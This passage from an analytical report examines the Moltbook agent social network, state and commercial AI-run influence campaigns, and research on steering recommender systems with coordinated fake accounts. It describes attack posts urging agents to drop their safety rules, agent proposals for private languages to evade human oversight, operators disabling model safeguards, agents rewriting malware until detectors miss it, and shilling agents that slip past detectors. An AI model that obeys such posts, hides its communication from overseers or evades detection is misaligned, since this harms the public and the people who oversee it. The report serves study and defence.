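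Some apparent crowds on Moltbook were the work of very few people. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in Li's initial sample, nearly all of them on 5 February. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li infers that a single operator ran them all from a script.

Each of these accounts varied its comments more than a typical agent did. A detector that looked only for similar wording would probably have missed them, but their timing exposed them. Timing might also expose the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe, which would vary their wording too. But an operator who read Li's paper could add random delays, and the script showed no sign of planning or of adapting to replies.

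*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) found an even cruder flood of posts on 31 January. Two accounts, probably run by one operator, published 7,179 spam posts that day, 4,999 of them in a single minute. Most carried the slogan "No more humans", so counting hostile posts that afternoon would have made hostility to people look widespread among agents.

The voting was just as unreliable. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Wang and colleagues in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports that the top 1% of accounts received 97.0%. These figures are weak evidence that the agents were flocking to a few leaders, because one popular post described a flaw in the voting system and included working code that sent 50 votes at once. The highest-scoring post in Zhang and colleagues' data had 730,718 upvotes,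 about 27 for every agent in the dataset.

This also weakens one of Zhang and colleagues' more alarming findings. Posts that attacked other agents or urged them to abandon their safety rules had an average score of 309, compared with 51 for normal posts, and the researchers conclude that the ranking system amplified attacks. They flagged 15,915 attacks, including comments, so the attack posts' combined score was at most about 4.9 million. The four highest-scoring posts, all of them attacks, had 2.77 million upvotes between them, which is more than half of that total. Three of the four came from accounts in the suspected bot farm that Li identified. An operator running a voting script seems at least as good an explanation for the high scores as agents favoring calls to rebel.

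### How the agents treated one another

Zhang and colleagues found 148,273 pairs of agents in which at least one had replied to the other. Both agents had replied in only 4.1% of them. Li found a rate of 1.09% in a different sample and gives 20% to 30% as typical of human social networks. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compared Moltbook directly with Reddit and also found far more two-way exchange among Reddit's users.

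The threads were also shallow. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 88.8% of comments replied directly to a post, and only 0.09% were two or more levels below those. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) reports that in the first 60 days, 72% of posts received no comment, and that half of all comments had appeared by day nine.

These figures cover every account, including those that people were directing, so they don't show how agents behave on their own, although they are often read that way. They are still evidence against the idea that a society was forming on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of agents building on one another's work. The apparent culture was mostly separate posts in a common style.

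Moltbook doesn't show that agents are unable to coordinate. An agent that wakes every four hours and reads the newest posts may never see a reply to its last comment, and Moltbook gave its agents no common goal. In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, agents with a shared goal and a list of teammates re-shared almost only one another's posts. Moltbook is decent evidence that agents don't organize themselves without a reason, but it is little evidence of what they would do for an operator who had a goal.

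### Dangers that the hoaxes obscured

Some people think the debunking went too far, because it hardly matters whether a person or an agent wrote a malicious post if other agents read it and obey. 10a Labs makes this argument about security and says the risk is that agents "are designed to be trusting", not that they are conscious.

10a Labs classified 18.28% of 228,684 posts as harmful. Most of those were labelled "manipulative", a category the researchers acknowledge may be too broad. Plainly malicious posts made up 1.48%. One malicious post offered free access to a Claude model through an unknown server, which could have read everything an agent sent. Another invited agents to join a "hospital" by running a single command.

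An agent that read 50 random posts would have about a 53% chance of seeing at least one malicious post. 10a Labs measured exposure, not the resulting damage, so it is unknown how many agents followed the malicious instructions. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 4.9% of the responses to attacks were compliant, though an agent that wrote a compliant reply didn't necessarily run the command. Defensive responses made up 7.5%, and 17.0% treated the attack as a topic for philosophical discussion.

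A controlled experiment gives a better idea of how trusting agents are. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, put six agents on a shared coding project and gave one of them an idea to spread, with instructions that the researchers had refined over many rounds to make the idea catch on. A love of whales spread easily. Belief in AI supremacy took hold among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. A brief warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all the spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited", which seems right for models of that generation, provided owners include the warning.

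Private channels are harder to assess. More than 500 Moltbook posts proposed new languages for agents, either to save computing costs or to evade human oversight. One viral post called for encrypted spaces that neither the server nor any human could read. The agent that wrote it belonged to the maker of an encrypted messaging tool, and later said its owner could read everything it sent. The post was partly an advertisement, but the tool was real, and other owners might not read their agents' messages.

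One statistical argument for concern is that if hundreds of thousands of agents can talk in private, some of them are probably plotting. This assumes that the agents are independent, but a thousand copies with one owner and one set of instructions are closer to one independent agent than to a thousand. The argument also depends on having some reason to think that a given agent would plot at all. But studies of Moltbook's public posts can't refute it, because they don't cover private messages.

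Responsibility for the harm is also unclear. If an agent follows a stranger's instructions and leaks its owner's passwords, the blame could fall on the stranger, the owner, the company that trained the model, OpenClaw's developers or Moltbook. Schlicht said he "didn't write one line of code" for the site and had an AI assistant build it. 10a Labs warns of "outcomes that no single human directly controls". But somebody chose to connect each agent, so people do bear responsibility, and the difficulty is deciding how to divide it.

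Fears that Moltbook's posts would corrupt future AI models now look exaggerated. When Brach and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-14B on 232,000 of the posts, its score on a truthfulness test fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. The score fell almost as far, to 21.4%, when they trained it on the same number of Reddit posts instead. They call Moltbook a "harmless slopocalypse", except for rare but serious problems such as the passwords and cryptocurrency wallet keys that agents posted publicly.

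### What became of the site

In February Moltbook added a test to keep people out, a math puzzle in garbled text that a language model can read faster than a person. People can get past it by giving the puzzle to an AI. On 10 March Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it was buying the site, which would give Moltbook an owner that regulators know how to reach. Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, were to join Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* (Sobhan, 2026).

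Moltbook is still running. It received 2.1 million posts in its first seven weeks, but *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) excludes 21% of them, mostly automated posts for creating crypto tokens. By June Moltbook claimed 2.9 million registered agents, of which about 207,000, or 7%, had a verified human owner. Some owners are still attached to the site. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (September 2026) studies how people keep their agents' posts novel. One agent in the study describes Moltbook as the place for "things I can't put in a tourism post about a noodle shop".

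### Which claims about each risk the case supports

Moltbook supports the claim that people will react strongly to AI before it has done much. Prominent technologists took unverified posts as a sign of a historic change, and speculators bought a memecoin within a day. Moltbook doesn't support the claim that such reactions are very dangerous. There is no record of the panic leading to violence like the later attacks on AI companies, and nobody seems to have measured how much the memecoin's buyers lost. Karpathy also changed his mind within days, as one would expect if panics tend to die down.

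Moltbook supports the claims about the cost and deceptiveness of agent swarms better than the claims about their autonomy. One operator could apparently write a third of the site's comments, and a few accounts could fake enormous popularity. Moltbook was new and had almost no defenses, so these tricks would be harder to repeat on X or Facebook. The agents that attacked Hugging Face a few months later pursued a shared goal that no person had given them, but nothing in the public record shows Moltbook's agents doing the same.

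These studies offer little evidence for or against the view that recommendation algorithms are the shared cause. Most people saw Moltbook through screenshots on other platforms, and none of the studies measured how much those platforms' ranking helped the screenshots spread.

The two risks can also make each other worse. Someone who wants to start a panic about AI may need only posts that look like a rebellion, even if no agents are rebelling, and such posts were very easy to produce on Moltbook.

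## What AI-run influence campaigns have achieved

Moltbook had almost no human members to persuade, but in 2026 operators also put AI agents on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, where they could try to influence voters. To judge how well such campaigns work, it helps to separate activity (what the accounts did), reach (how many real people saw or followed them) and changed minds (how many people came to believe or do something they otherwise wouldn't have).

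An influence campaign can be very active and still reach very few people. Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, keeps trying to place political ads on Facebook in bulk. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), automated systems usually block the ads before anyone sees them.

### The New York Times investigation

The strongest claims about agents come from *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a New York Times investigation. It describes campaigns by Iran, China and groups in Israel that needed very little human involvement. The operators downloaded Chinese open-source models, which anyone can modify, and in most cases turned off the safeguards against creating fake accounts. They then launched hundreds of agents, which opened accounts on the four platforms, filled them with false posts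 about politics and current events, and coordinated their messages. US officials told the Times that this was one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign.

Those officials were not authorized to speak publicly, and the Times also relied on security researchers. Intelligence agencies may well know things about the operators that outsiders don't, but outsiders can't check how much the AI agents did alone. The Chinese campaign is especially hard to assess. ChinaTechNews's summary, *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), reports only that China experimented with the same basic approach, and gives no number of accounts or followers.

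People chose the targets, disabled the safeguards and started the agents, and Frenkel and colleagues call the campaigns "crude" in the Times. Some retellings of the Times report overstated the agents' independence. Adelson (2026), in *מטריד ומסוכן במיוחד* ("Especially disturbing and dangerous"), wrote for the Israeli site Ynet that the new bot armies no longer need a human operator.

The Iranian campaign's accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, posted memes and criticism of Republicans, and tagged journalists and politicians. Nearly 80,000 people followed them in the first half of 2026.

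Meta's report describes what is probably the same network. Meta removed 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts that people in Iran ran under the names of invented activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington and San Diego. About 79,400 accounts followed the Instagram ones. If this is the network in the Times report, 35 accounts attracted the whole audience, so its reach depended little on the number of accounts. Meta writes that only some of the content was AI-generated, and its description of the network doesn't mention agents. Both reports can be true, because a platform can see what an account does without knowing what software controls it.

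### IntelEye's accounts

One of the two Israeli campaigns is better documented because the company behind it, IntelEye, has admitted what it did. IntelEye is a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), its co-founder Maor Sellek told The New York Times that IntelEye bought 10,000 social media accounts and gave control of them to agents running on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-source model. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked.

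The agents commented on posts about Israel's upcoming national elections, some supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some opposing him. Sellek said the comments were meant to boost engagement and were not very successful. Meta said it had found and removed most of the accounts.

IntelEye denies running influence campaigns. Sellek called the work "defensive research and testing", meant to show how people could misuse poorly protected models and to improve detection. He conceded that the company should have told the platforms about it.

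Commenting on both sides fits IntelEye's claim of a harmless test fairly well, since it would be an odd way to help one candidate win. But it would also fit a company practicing a service it hoped to sell later, or trying to make an argument angrier. Testing whether DeepSeek would run fake accounts did not require a real election, and the Israelis who read the comments hadn't agreed to take part. IntelEye's statement about poor engagement also deserves some caution, because a company that calls its work a harmless test has a reason to play down its effect, though Meta's removal of most of the accounts makes the statement easier to believe.

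It isn't clear why nine out of ten accounts failed. The platforms may have blocked them, or the seller may have supplied dead ones. An operator with the same failure rate would have to buy ten accounts for each one it wanted to use. Enough accounts exist to do this. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that somebody had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to sell once they were old enough to look genuine. At IntelEye's failure rate, about 57,500 of them would work. Meta discusses these accounts as a tool for fraud, but a buyer could use them for politics.

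### What Meta and OpenAI removed

Besides several offshoots of Doppelganger, Meta's report describes nine covert networks that it removed, mostly in the first half of 2026.

| Origin and main targets | Accounts, Pages and groups removed | Page followers | Instagram followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel; France, UK, Australia, Iran, US and African countries | 1,263 | 32,500 | 248,000 |
| France and Spain; France and West and Central Africa | 38 | 184,200 | 5,400 |
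| Iran; Azerbaijan | 118 | 23,600 | 77,200 |
| Iran; US | 35 | Not given | 79,400 |
| Russia; Ukraine, Moldova, Middle East and Africa | 41 | 64,600 | Not given |
| Iran; Nigeria, South Africa and others | 48 | 12,800 | 4,200 |
| Russia; Hungary | 10 | 15,200 | Not given |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria; US and Europe | 88 | Not given | 500 |
| Russia; France and other Western countries | 24 | 200 | 200 |

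Follower counts are a rough guide to reach. One person can follow several accounts, a follower may never see a post, and some followers may be fake. Meta does not estimate how many of the followers were real people, and it does not report any measure of whether the networks changed people's minds.

All nine networks used generative AI in some form, so the table has no network without AI for comparison. The networks that used AI more elaborately did not have larger audiences. The Russian operators in the last row invented a think tank, the International Burke Institute, and gave its imaginary analysts AI-generated photos, biographies and videos. They spent about $6,400 on ads and ended up with at most 400 followers, which is roughly $16 or more per follower.

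The network from France and Spain, which Meta links to freelancers probably working for Russians, spent $21,400 and had up to 189,600 followers, or about 11 cents each. Its operators had first run patriotic ads with no political message, and then put political posts in front of the audience those ads attracted. That is an old marketing trick, and it seems to have helped more than convincing fake faces did. (The comparison is crude, because some operators may buy ads for views and not care about followers.)

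The Israeli network in the first row was the most automated. Its operators connected an AI company's model to clusters of fake accounts, which mass-produced comments that fitted each post and made the network's main accounts look popular. The operators called this method "Mother-Child". Meta describes the network as influence for hire but does not name the company. Meta removed 1,044 Instagram accounts, which is close to IntelEye's working total, but the listed targets do not include Israel, so this is probably a different operation.

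OpenAI can see less of a campaign's audience than Meta can, but more of how the operators use a model. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI's report on the Burke Institute, found that the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write short posts promoting articles on the institute's website. Most of the articles were stolen. OpenAI checked 36 that the site linked to its supposed experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. Typical social media posts got few views, but Telegram channels connected to the operation had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

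OpenAI rates the reach of influence campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (activity on a single platform that stays within the campaign's own accounts) to six. OpenAI put the Burke campaign at the lower end of category three, which covers campaigns on several platforms with some sign of reaching real audiences.

Two Chinese campaigns did worse. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) puts them in category one and reports that most of their posts got little or no engagement. The operators of one campaign, who probably worked for a private company with provincial government clients, posed as Americans on X and complained that AI data centers were raising household electricity bills. The other campaign attacked US tariffs and technology policy, and related accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked.

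The data center campaign was a small attempt by outsiders to use AI to inflame human reactions to AI. The operators joined an argument that Americans were already having, and OpenAI found no evidence that their posts spread beyond their own activity, so the campaign does little to explain the local opposition to data centers. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting how little the campaign achieved, because it depends on data centers and might benefit if people saw their opponents as foreign puppets.

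### Do autonomous swarms exist yet?

Three weeks after the Times investigation, Schroeder and a different group of co-authors reached a more cautious conclusion in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026). They find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They distinguish swarms from AI-assisted writing and from fake personas that people manage centrally. Meta similarly said in its August report that it had not yet seen threat actors use agents "extensively at scale".

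The campaigns on record can be placed on a scale of autonomy.

| What the AI does | Campaigns at this level |
|---|---|
| Writes posts or makes images, which people publish | The Burke Institute; the two Chinese campaigns that OpenAI reported |
| Writes comments that software posts automatically | The Israeli network that Meta removed |
| Decides what existing accounts should do | An influence-for-hire operation in 2025; IntelEye |
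| Handles every stage, from opening accounts to coordinating them | The Iranian and Chinese campaigns, according to US officials |
| Runs a large campaign for months, adapting its plans with very little oversight | None clearly documented |

*Anthropic Details Misuse of Claude AI in Influence and Fraud Campaigns* describes the 2025 operation. Its operators had Claude write posts and make tactical decisions for more than 100 bot accounts. IntelEye's agents probably belong at the same level, because the company bought the accounts instead of having the agents open them.

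On this scale, the Times and Schroeder's group mostly agree. Agents could handle every stage of a campaign without being a swarm. An agent can open accounts, post and coordinate messages for a few months without remembering earlier conversations, or noticing that an argument is failing and trying another. Published reports on the Iranian campaign contain little information about whether its agents did any of that. If they did, the campaign would belong near the bottom row, though it would still be unclear whether hundreds of agents count as large scale.

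The strength of the evidence is disputed. The claim that the first crude swarms appeared in 2026 depends on trusting the unnamed officials. Someone who accepts only what outsiders can check would probably accept the evidence only as far as IntelEye. If the 35 accounts that Meta removed are the Iranian campaign, Meta's evidence alone would put that campaign in the first row of the table, three rows above where the officials' version puts it.

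Operators may not want their AI to be more autonomous. Schroeder and Lutscher's group expect that hybrid operations could combine the speed of AI with people's local knowledge and credibility. In their study of Mali and Ethiopia, they point out that a shortage of training data in African languages may make AI campaigns there less effective, but may also weaken the tools that defenders use against them. The network from France and Spain, which targeted Mali among other countries, already looked like a hybrid. Its freelancers ran locally branded Pages, and it had one of the largest audiences in Meta's report.

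### A covert test on Reddit

None of these cases shows whether AI accounts can persuade people who don't know they are reading AI. A controversial experiment by University of Zurich researchers is more informative. Over about four months from late 2024 to early 2025, they secretly ran AI accounts that posted more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to comments that change their view.

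*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft paper, reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments. If 3 in 100 human comments earned a delta, 9 to 18 in 100 AI comments would. This is a large effect, and the models used are now old.

The effect is unlikely to be the same on Facebook, because users of r/changemyview, unlike most people scrolling through a feed, have asked to hear opposing arguments. The researchers also compared the AI with ordinary commenters, who include people writing a single hurried line, and a delta doesn't show whether someone still held the new view a month later. A researcher checked the comments before they were posted, so the accounts rank low on the scale of autonomy. The experiment tested how persuasive AI-written arguments are to people who read them, but barely tested whether AI accounts can get people to read them.

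Some of the accounts also falsely claimed to be a survivor of sexual assault or a trauma counselor. These lies may have made their arguments more convincing, and they are a large part of why the experiment was wrong. Nobody on the forum had consented, and some users may have confided in a person who didn't exist. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

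This makes it hard to get better evidence. Repeating the experiment in the month before an election would be more informative but much harder to defend. Researchers could instead recruit people who agree in advance that some accounts they meet may be AI, and explain afterward which ones were. The warning would probably make participants more suspicious than real users are, so the study might understate the effect. After a platform removes a network, it could also let researchers compare people who saw the posts with similar people who didn't, which would cause no further harm. Researchers studied Russia's 2016 operation in roughly this way. The comparison is imperfect because people who see such posts may already lean toward their message.

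### Do agents persuade poorly, or do successful campaigns go unseen?

Most of the recorded failures in 2026 happened before agents had a chance to persuade anyone, because accounts didn't work, platforms removed them or posts found no audience. IntelEye's comments attracted little engagement, and most of the posts in the Chinese campaigns attracted almost none. Agents may also be bad at persuading people outside experiments, but posts that nobody reads aren't evidence either way. If an AI account were six times as persuasive as a human one but reached a hundredth of the audience, it would change 6% as many minds.

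The Iranian campaign is harder to dismiss because it had an audience. If all 79,400 followers were American voters and the posts changed the votes of 1% of them, that would be 794 of the about 155 million votes cast in the 2024 presidential election. A national survey would almost certainly miss a change that small. The lack of any visible effect on opinion is therefore weak evidence that the posts failed to persuade, but better evidence that a campaign of this size does little damage nationally even if it persuades some people.

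The other explanation is that the better campaigns are still running. If there were 90 clumsy campaigns and 10 skilled ones, and platforms caught 80% of the clumsy ones but only 10% of the skilled, they would catch 72 clumsy campaigns and one skilled one. Readers of their reports would think that skilled campaigns hardly exist, although they would make up a third of the 27 still running. These numbers are invented, but some bias of this kind is almost unavoidable. It also weakens Meta's conclusion that detection based on behavior still works against AI, because Meta drew that conclusion from the networks it caught.

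The Burke Institute operation shows how a campaign could go undetected. OpenAI found it because its operators had used ChatGPT for promotional posts, and Meta found its part of the network after OpenAI shared information. If the operators had run an open model on their own computers, no model developer would have seen their prompts. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasizes locally run models. The campaigns that AI companies report may therefore come disproportionately from operators who were careless about which model they used.

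Agents could also help operators avoid detection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage group that had agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it each time it was detected, until it passed. An influence operator could try the same with fake accounts, changing how they behave each time a platform removed some. This would be slower and less certain, because platforms don't let outsiders privately test accounts against their detectors, and the operator would lose an account with every failure.

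A huge hidden success still seems unlikely, because a campaign that influenced millions of people would need many accounts or very popular ones, and journalists, rival politicians and the platforms' own staff would have reasons to investigate where they came from. Reports also come from several sources, including US intelligence, which noticed the campaigns described in the Times investigation, and OpenAI, whose tip helped Meta.

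Small successes are much easier to miss. The vote-counting campaign would have to reach only a few thousand people in one county, and a few dozen votes can decide a local election. If 2,000 residents read its posts and 2% of them decided not to vote as a result, the election would lose 40 votes. A national poll couldn't detect the change, and the campaign's audience would be smaller than those of seven of the nine networks Meta listed. Poor reach probably explains most of the failures on record, but the record can't rule out local campaigns that worked.

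## How agents could influence the algorithm from outside

A local campaign may need only a few thousand readers, but its posts still have to appear in their feeds. An operator who can't edit the platform's code is limited to what any account can do, such as posting, following, liking and replying. Those actions can get the agents' own posts shown to more people. If the platform trains its ranking model on those actions, they can also influence what the platform shows other people.

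### The fox8 botnet

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes an early attempt to gain reach with AI, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently ran on ChatGPT. The researchers searched for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. In a sample of 100 accounts that had posted it, 76 probably belonged to people quoting ChatGPT. But some of the others kept linking to the same three suspicious websites, and the researchers found the rest of the network through those links. They named it fox8, after one of the sites.

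The fox8 accounts used stolen selfies and mostly promoted cryptocurrency. They also replied to and reposted one another to inflate their engagement. Replies between fox8 accounts were about 12 times as common as replies between accounts in a comparison group that had posted the same phrase. Software that detects AI-written text couldn't reliably tell the bots from people, but the bots followed and replied to one another in a pattern that people don't produce.

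It is less clear how many people the fox8 accounts reached. They had 74 followers on average, about 14 of which were other fox8 accounts. That leaves about 60 outside followers each, or at most 69,000 people in total, since some may have followed more than one account. The 31 Instagram accounts in the Iranian network that Meta removed in 2026 had more followers than that.

In a 2026 article republished by Stuff, Menczer wrote that fox8 had tricked X's algorithm into showing its posts more widely and had gained significant influence. He may be right, but counts of followers, replies and reposts don't show how often the feed displayed a post. (Menczer also co-wrote the *Science* article on swarms, so his two warnings aren't independent.)

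Studies of other coordinated accounts give mixed results. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, reconstructed how 49,331 tweets about the 2019 UK election spread and found that coordinated accounts had limited influence. They also simulated how messages would spread through the retweet networks of state-backed campaigns. In several of these networks, the campaign's accounts spread messages at least as well as the best-connected accounts. In a few of the networks, though, the campaign's own accounts made up more than a third of the total. The simulations show that some campaigns are well positioned in a network, but not how many ordinary users saw their posts.

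### Infiltrating a simulated community

Menczer's group used simulations to compare the tactics open to fake accounts. Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, built a network of about 10,000 users from Twitter data and added about 500 fake accounts. Each user saw the 15 most recent posts from the accounts they followed. When a user reposted something, the probability of choosing post *m* was

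$$P(m) = \frac{a_m e_m r_m}{\sum_j a_j e_j r_j}$$

where *a* is the post's appeal, *e* is how many times the accounts that the user follows have shared it, and *r* is how recent it is. If five of those accounts have shared one post and one has shared another, the first is five times as likely to be reposted, other things being equal. Several fake accounts can therefore create a synthetic consensus.

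Each post also had a quality score from 0 to 1, which did not affect the user's choice. The fake accounts posted only material that scored 0. Truong and colleagues measured the average quality of what users saw, relative to the same network without fake accounts.

| What the fake accounts did | Chance that a user follows a given fake account | Quality left |
|---|---|---|
| Gained many followers | 10% | Less than 50% |
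| Shared each post 64 times | 1% | Less than 70% |
| Made every post as appealing as possible | 1% | About 70% |
| Gained many followers and did either of the other two | 10% | 40% |
| Did all three | 10% | 30% |

Truong and colleagues conclude that infiltration, or getting real users to follow fake accounts, does the most damage. But with a 10% chance of following each of 500 fake accounts, the average user would follow 50 of them and about 180 real accounts, so more than a fifth of the accounts they follow would be fake. Each fake account would have about 1,000 followers, compared with 74 for Fox8's accounts.

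The ranking of tactics also depends on the ranges tested, because 10% infiltration and sharing a post 64 times have no common scale. Infiltration below 10% may still matter a lot. *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019), which used an earlier version of the model, found that quality dropped sharply once infiltration passed about 1%.

More surprisingly, fake accounts did less damage when they concentrated on popular users than when they gained followers at random. The popular users' feeds filled up with bad posts, while most other people saw fewer of them. But Truong and colleagues averaged quality over the whole network, so a campaign that ruined one community and left the others alone would look like a failure. If that community were the county in the vote-counting example, an operator who cared only about that county would have succeeded.

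The simulated feed had no personal recommendations and showed only posts from accounts the user followed. Real feeds also show many posts from other accounts, so agents may be able to reach people without infiltrating their communities first. Followers would still help on X, where posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score.

### Sixty playlists in a million

Steering is harder to study because its effect shows up in other people's recommendations after the model has learned from new data. The clearest measurements come from music. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested whether fans could promote a little-known artist by adding one song to playlists they already owned. They took a public version of the model the streaming service Deezer uses to suggest the next songs for a playlist and trained it on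 a million Spotify playlists.

Let α be the share of playlists that the fans alter. Success, S(α), is the share of unaltered playlists for which the trained model recommends the target song. The study then defines

$$\text{amplification} = \frac{S(\alpha) - S(0)}{\alpha}$$

An amplification of 1 means the song's share of recommendations matches its share of the training data. Unlike amplification by the feed, this measure compares recommendations with the fans' effort rather than with a neutral ordering.

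Suppose the fans control 60 of the million playlists, so α is 0.006%. The song is new, so S(0) is 0. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner report that a group of this size can achieve an amplification of up to 25. At an amplification of 25, the model would recommend the song for 0.006% × 25 = 0.15% of playlists, or 1,500 in every million. The researchers estimate that an average song that appears equally often in the data gets about a fortieth as many recommendations.

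Larger groups got more recommendations in total, but fewer for each playlist they altered. The last two columns below apply the formula to the amplification that Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measured.

| Playlists altered | Amplification, coordinated | Amplification, random position | Playlists that get the song, coordinated | Playlists that get the song, random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (0.02%) | 22.8 | 0 | 0.46% | 0 |
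| 1,000 (0.1%) | 16.4 | 3.4 | 1.6% | 0.34% |
| 2,000 (0.2%) | 10.7 | 4.3 | 2.1% | 0.86% |

Coordination helps because a recommender shows only the top few songs, so a song that just misses the list isn't shown at all. Suppose the model suggests ten songs after a certain opening sequence, and the tenth has followed that sequence three times in the data. If four fans all put the new song after that sequence, it could take tenth place. If they put it after four different sequences, it would have followed each only once and might never be recommended. A real model doesn't simply count, because it also learns from similar sequences. Small groups did best where there was little data and a few placements faced little competition.

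Each altered playlist still belonged to a real listener and differed from the original by one song. Overall recommendation quality barely fell, so a platform that checked only average accuracy might not notice the change. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that one person who controlled enough playlists could use the same methods for selfish ends.

There are good reasons not to apply an amplification of 25 to a social feed. The tests were offline, and no defender was trying to find the group or discount its playlists. The tests measured recommendations, not whether anyone played the song. A playlist can stay in the training data for years, whereas most posts matter for a day or two. People might lose interest in a post before a model learned to recommend it, so agents on social media would probably have to teach the model to favor a kind of post, such as complaints about election offices.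 Nobody has measured how much harder that is.

### Why a platform might not mind

Some human users already try to steer recommendations. In a survey of 100 people reported in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026), 32 said they had deliberately engaged with content, or avoided it, to influence what others saw. Some want to help authors or causes that they believe the algorithm suppresses.

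Fedorova and colleagues use game theory to work out when such a campaign succeeds. In their model, the platform can't learn everyone's tastes, so it keeps the strongest patterns in the ratings and drops the rest. Suppose 900 users like the same ten popular books, 100 users like four niche books, and each gives the books they like a rating of 1. In a table of ratings, the strength of each pattern (its singular value) is the square root of users times books:

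$$\sqrt{900 \times 10} \approx 95 \qquad \sqrt{100 \times 4} = 20$$

If the platform drops every pattern weaker than 25, it learns nothing about the niche readers and recommends popular books to them too. Some majority readers could fix this by also rating a niche book highly enough to lift the weaker pattern over the threshold, but not so highly that the platform misclassifies them as niche readers and gives them worse recommendations.

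The campaign can also benefit the platform. A platform that aims for accurate recommendations gains because niche readers get better ones, and one that aims for engagement gains from the extra activity. Fedorova and colleagues offer this as a reason to worry less about users' campaigns, but the engagement argument would also apply to a swarm of AI agents.

They also trained a language model on data from the website Goodreads to recommend books. A coordinated campaign greatly improved the recommendations for readers of the targeted niche books and hardly changed the model's overall accuracy. But the campaign included 80% of the users who mainly read the most popular books. The result is evidence that a large movement can steer a recommender, but not that a few hundred agents could.

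### Agents that pose as customers

Recent experiments have used AI agents to create fake data for attacks on recommender systems. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) reported that fake users run by language models could substantially raise an item's rank with little knowledge of the system. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested a group of agents that worked under a coordinator to try to get an unpopular film or product into real users' top ten recommendations.

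| Data | Users shown the item, no attack | Best earlier attack | Coordinated agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K (film ratings) | 0.18% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| Netflix (film ratings) | 0.06% | 0.63% | 1.8% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 0.04% | 0.58% | 1.6% |

The coordinated agents did nearly three times as well as the best earlier attack, but the benefit of coordination is uncertain. In a separate comparison, Nguyen and colleagues ran their method and two earlier ones on the same language models. With Claude Opus 4.5, coordinated agents got the item into the top ten for 4.2% of users, compared with 3.5% for the better of the earlier methods, an improvement of about 18%. Reach was low in absolute terms with both methods.

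Five detectors caught 57% to 92% of the fake accounts in three earlier attacks, but only 26% to 35% of the coordinated agents. In the tests with coordinated agents, the detectors classified only 33% to 40% of accounts correctly. Reversing every verdict would have been more accurate, so it is premature to conclude that the agents are undetectable.

In the tests of scale, fake accounts made up 0.5% to 3% of all users. IntelEye's roughly 1,000 working accounts would be 0.5% of a platform with 200,000 users. On a platform with 100 million users, the same share would take 500,000 accounts.

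Attackers can also target the AI agents that some people now let run their social media accounts. Whatever such an agent likes affects what the feed shows it next. *The Like Trap* (Xing, He and Li, 2026) found in a simulated feed that an attacker could exploit this by planting posts in advance. As the agent liked some of them, the feed showed it more, including posts far from its owner's interests.

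This kind of steering doesn't require the platform to retrain its model, because the ranker uses each account's recent likes directly. It changes only the targeted account's feed. The first planted posts have to be close to the account owner's interests, and later ones can't move away too quickly or too far. Suppose ordinary posts need a similarity of at least 0.8 to the owner's profile to be considered, where 1 is a perfect match. Under Xing and colleagues' assumptions, planted posts would stop getting through below about 0.59. Their standard setup also favored the attacker, who planted 200 posts among 2,000 ordinary ones to influence a single account.

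### Does AI-written text rank higher?

Agents could influence ranking systems more easily if those systems preferred AI-written text. Several earlier studies found that search systems do, but in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) traced the preference to how the systems are trained. They tested systems that match questions to passages by meaning, using human-written passages and versions reworded by the language model Llama 2.

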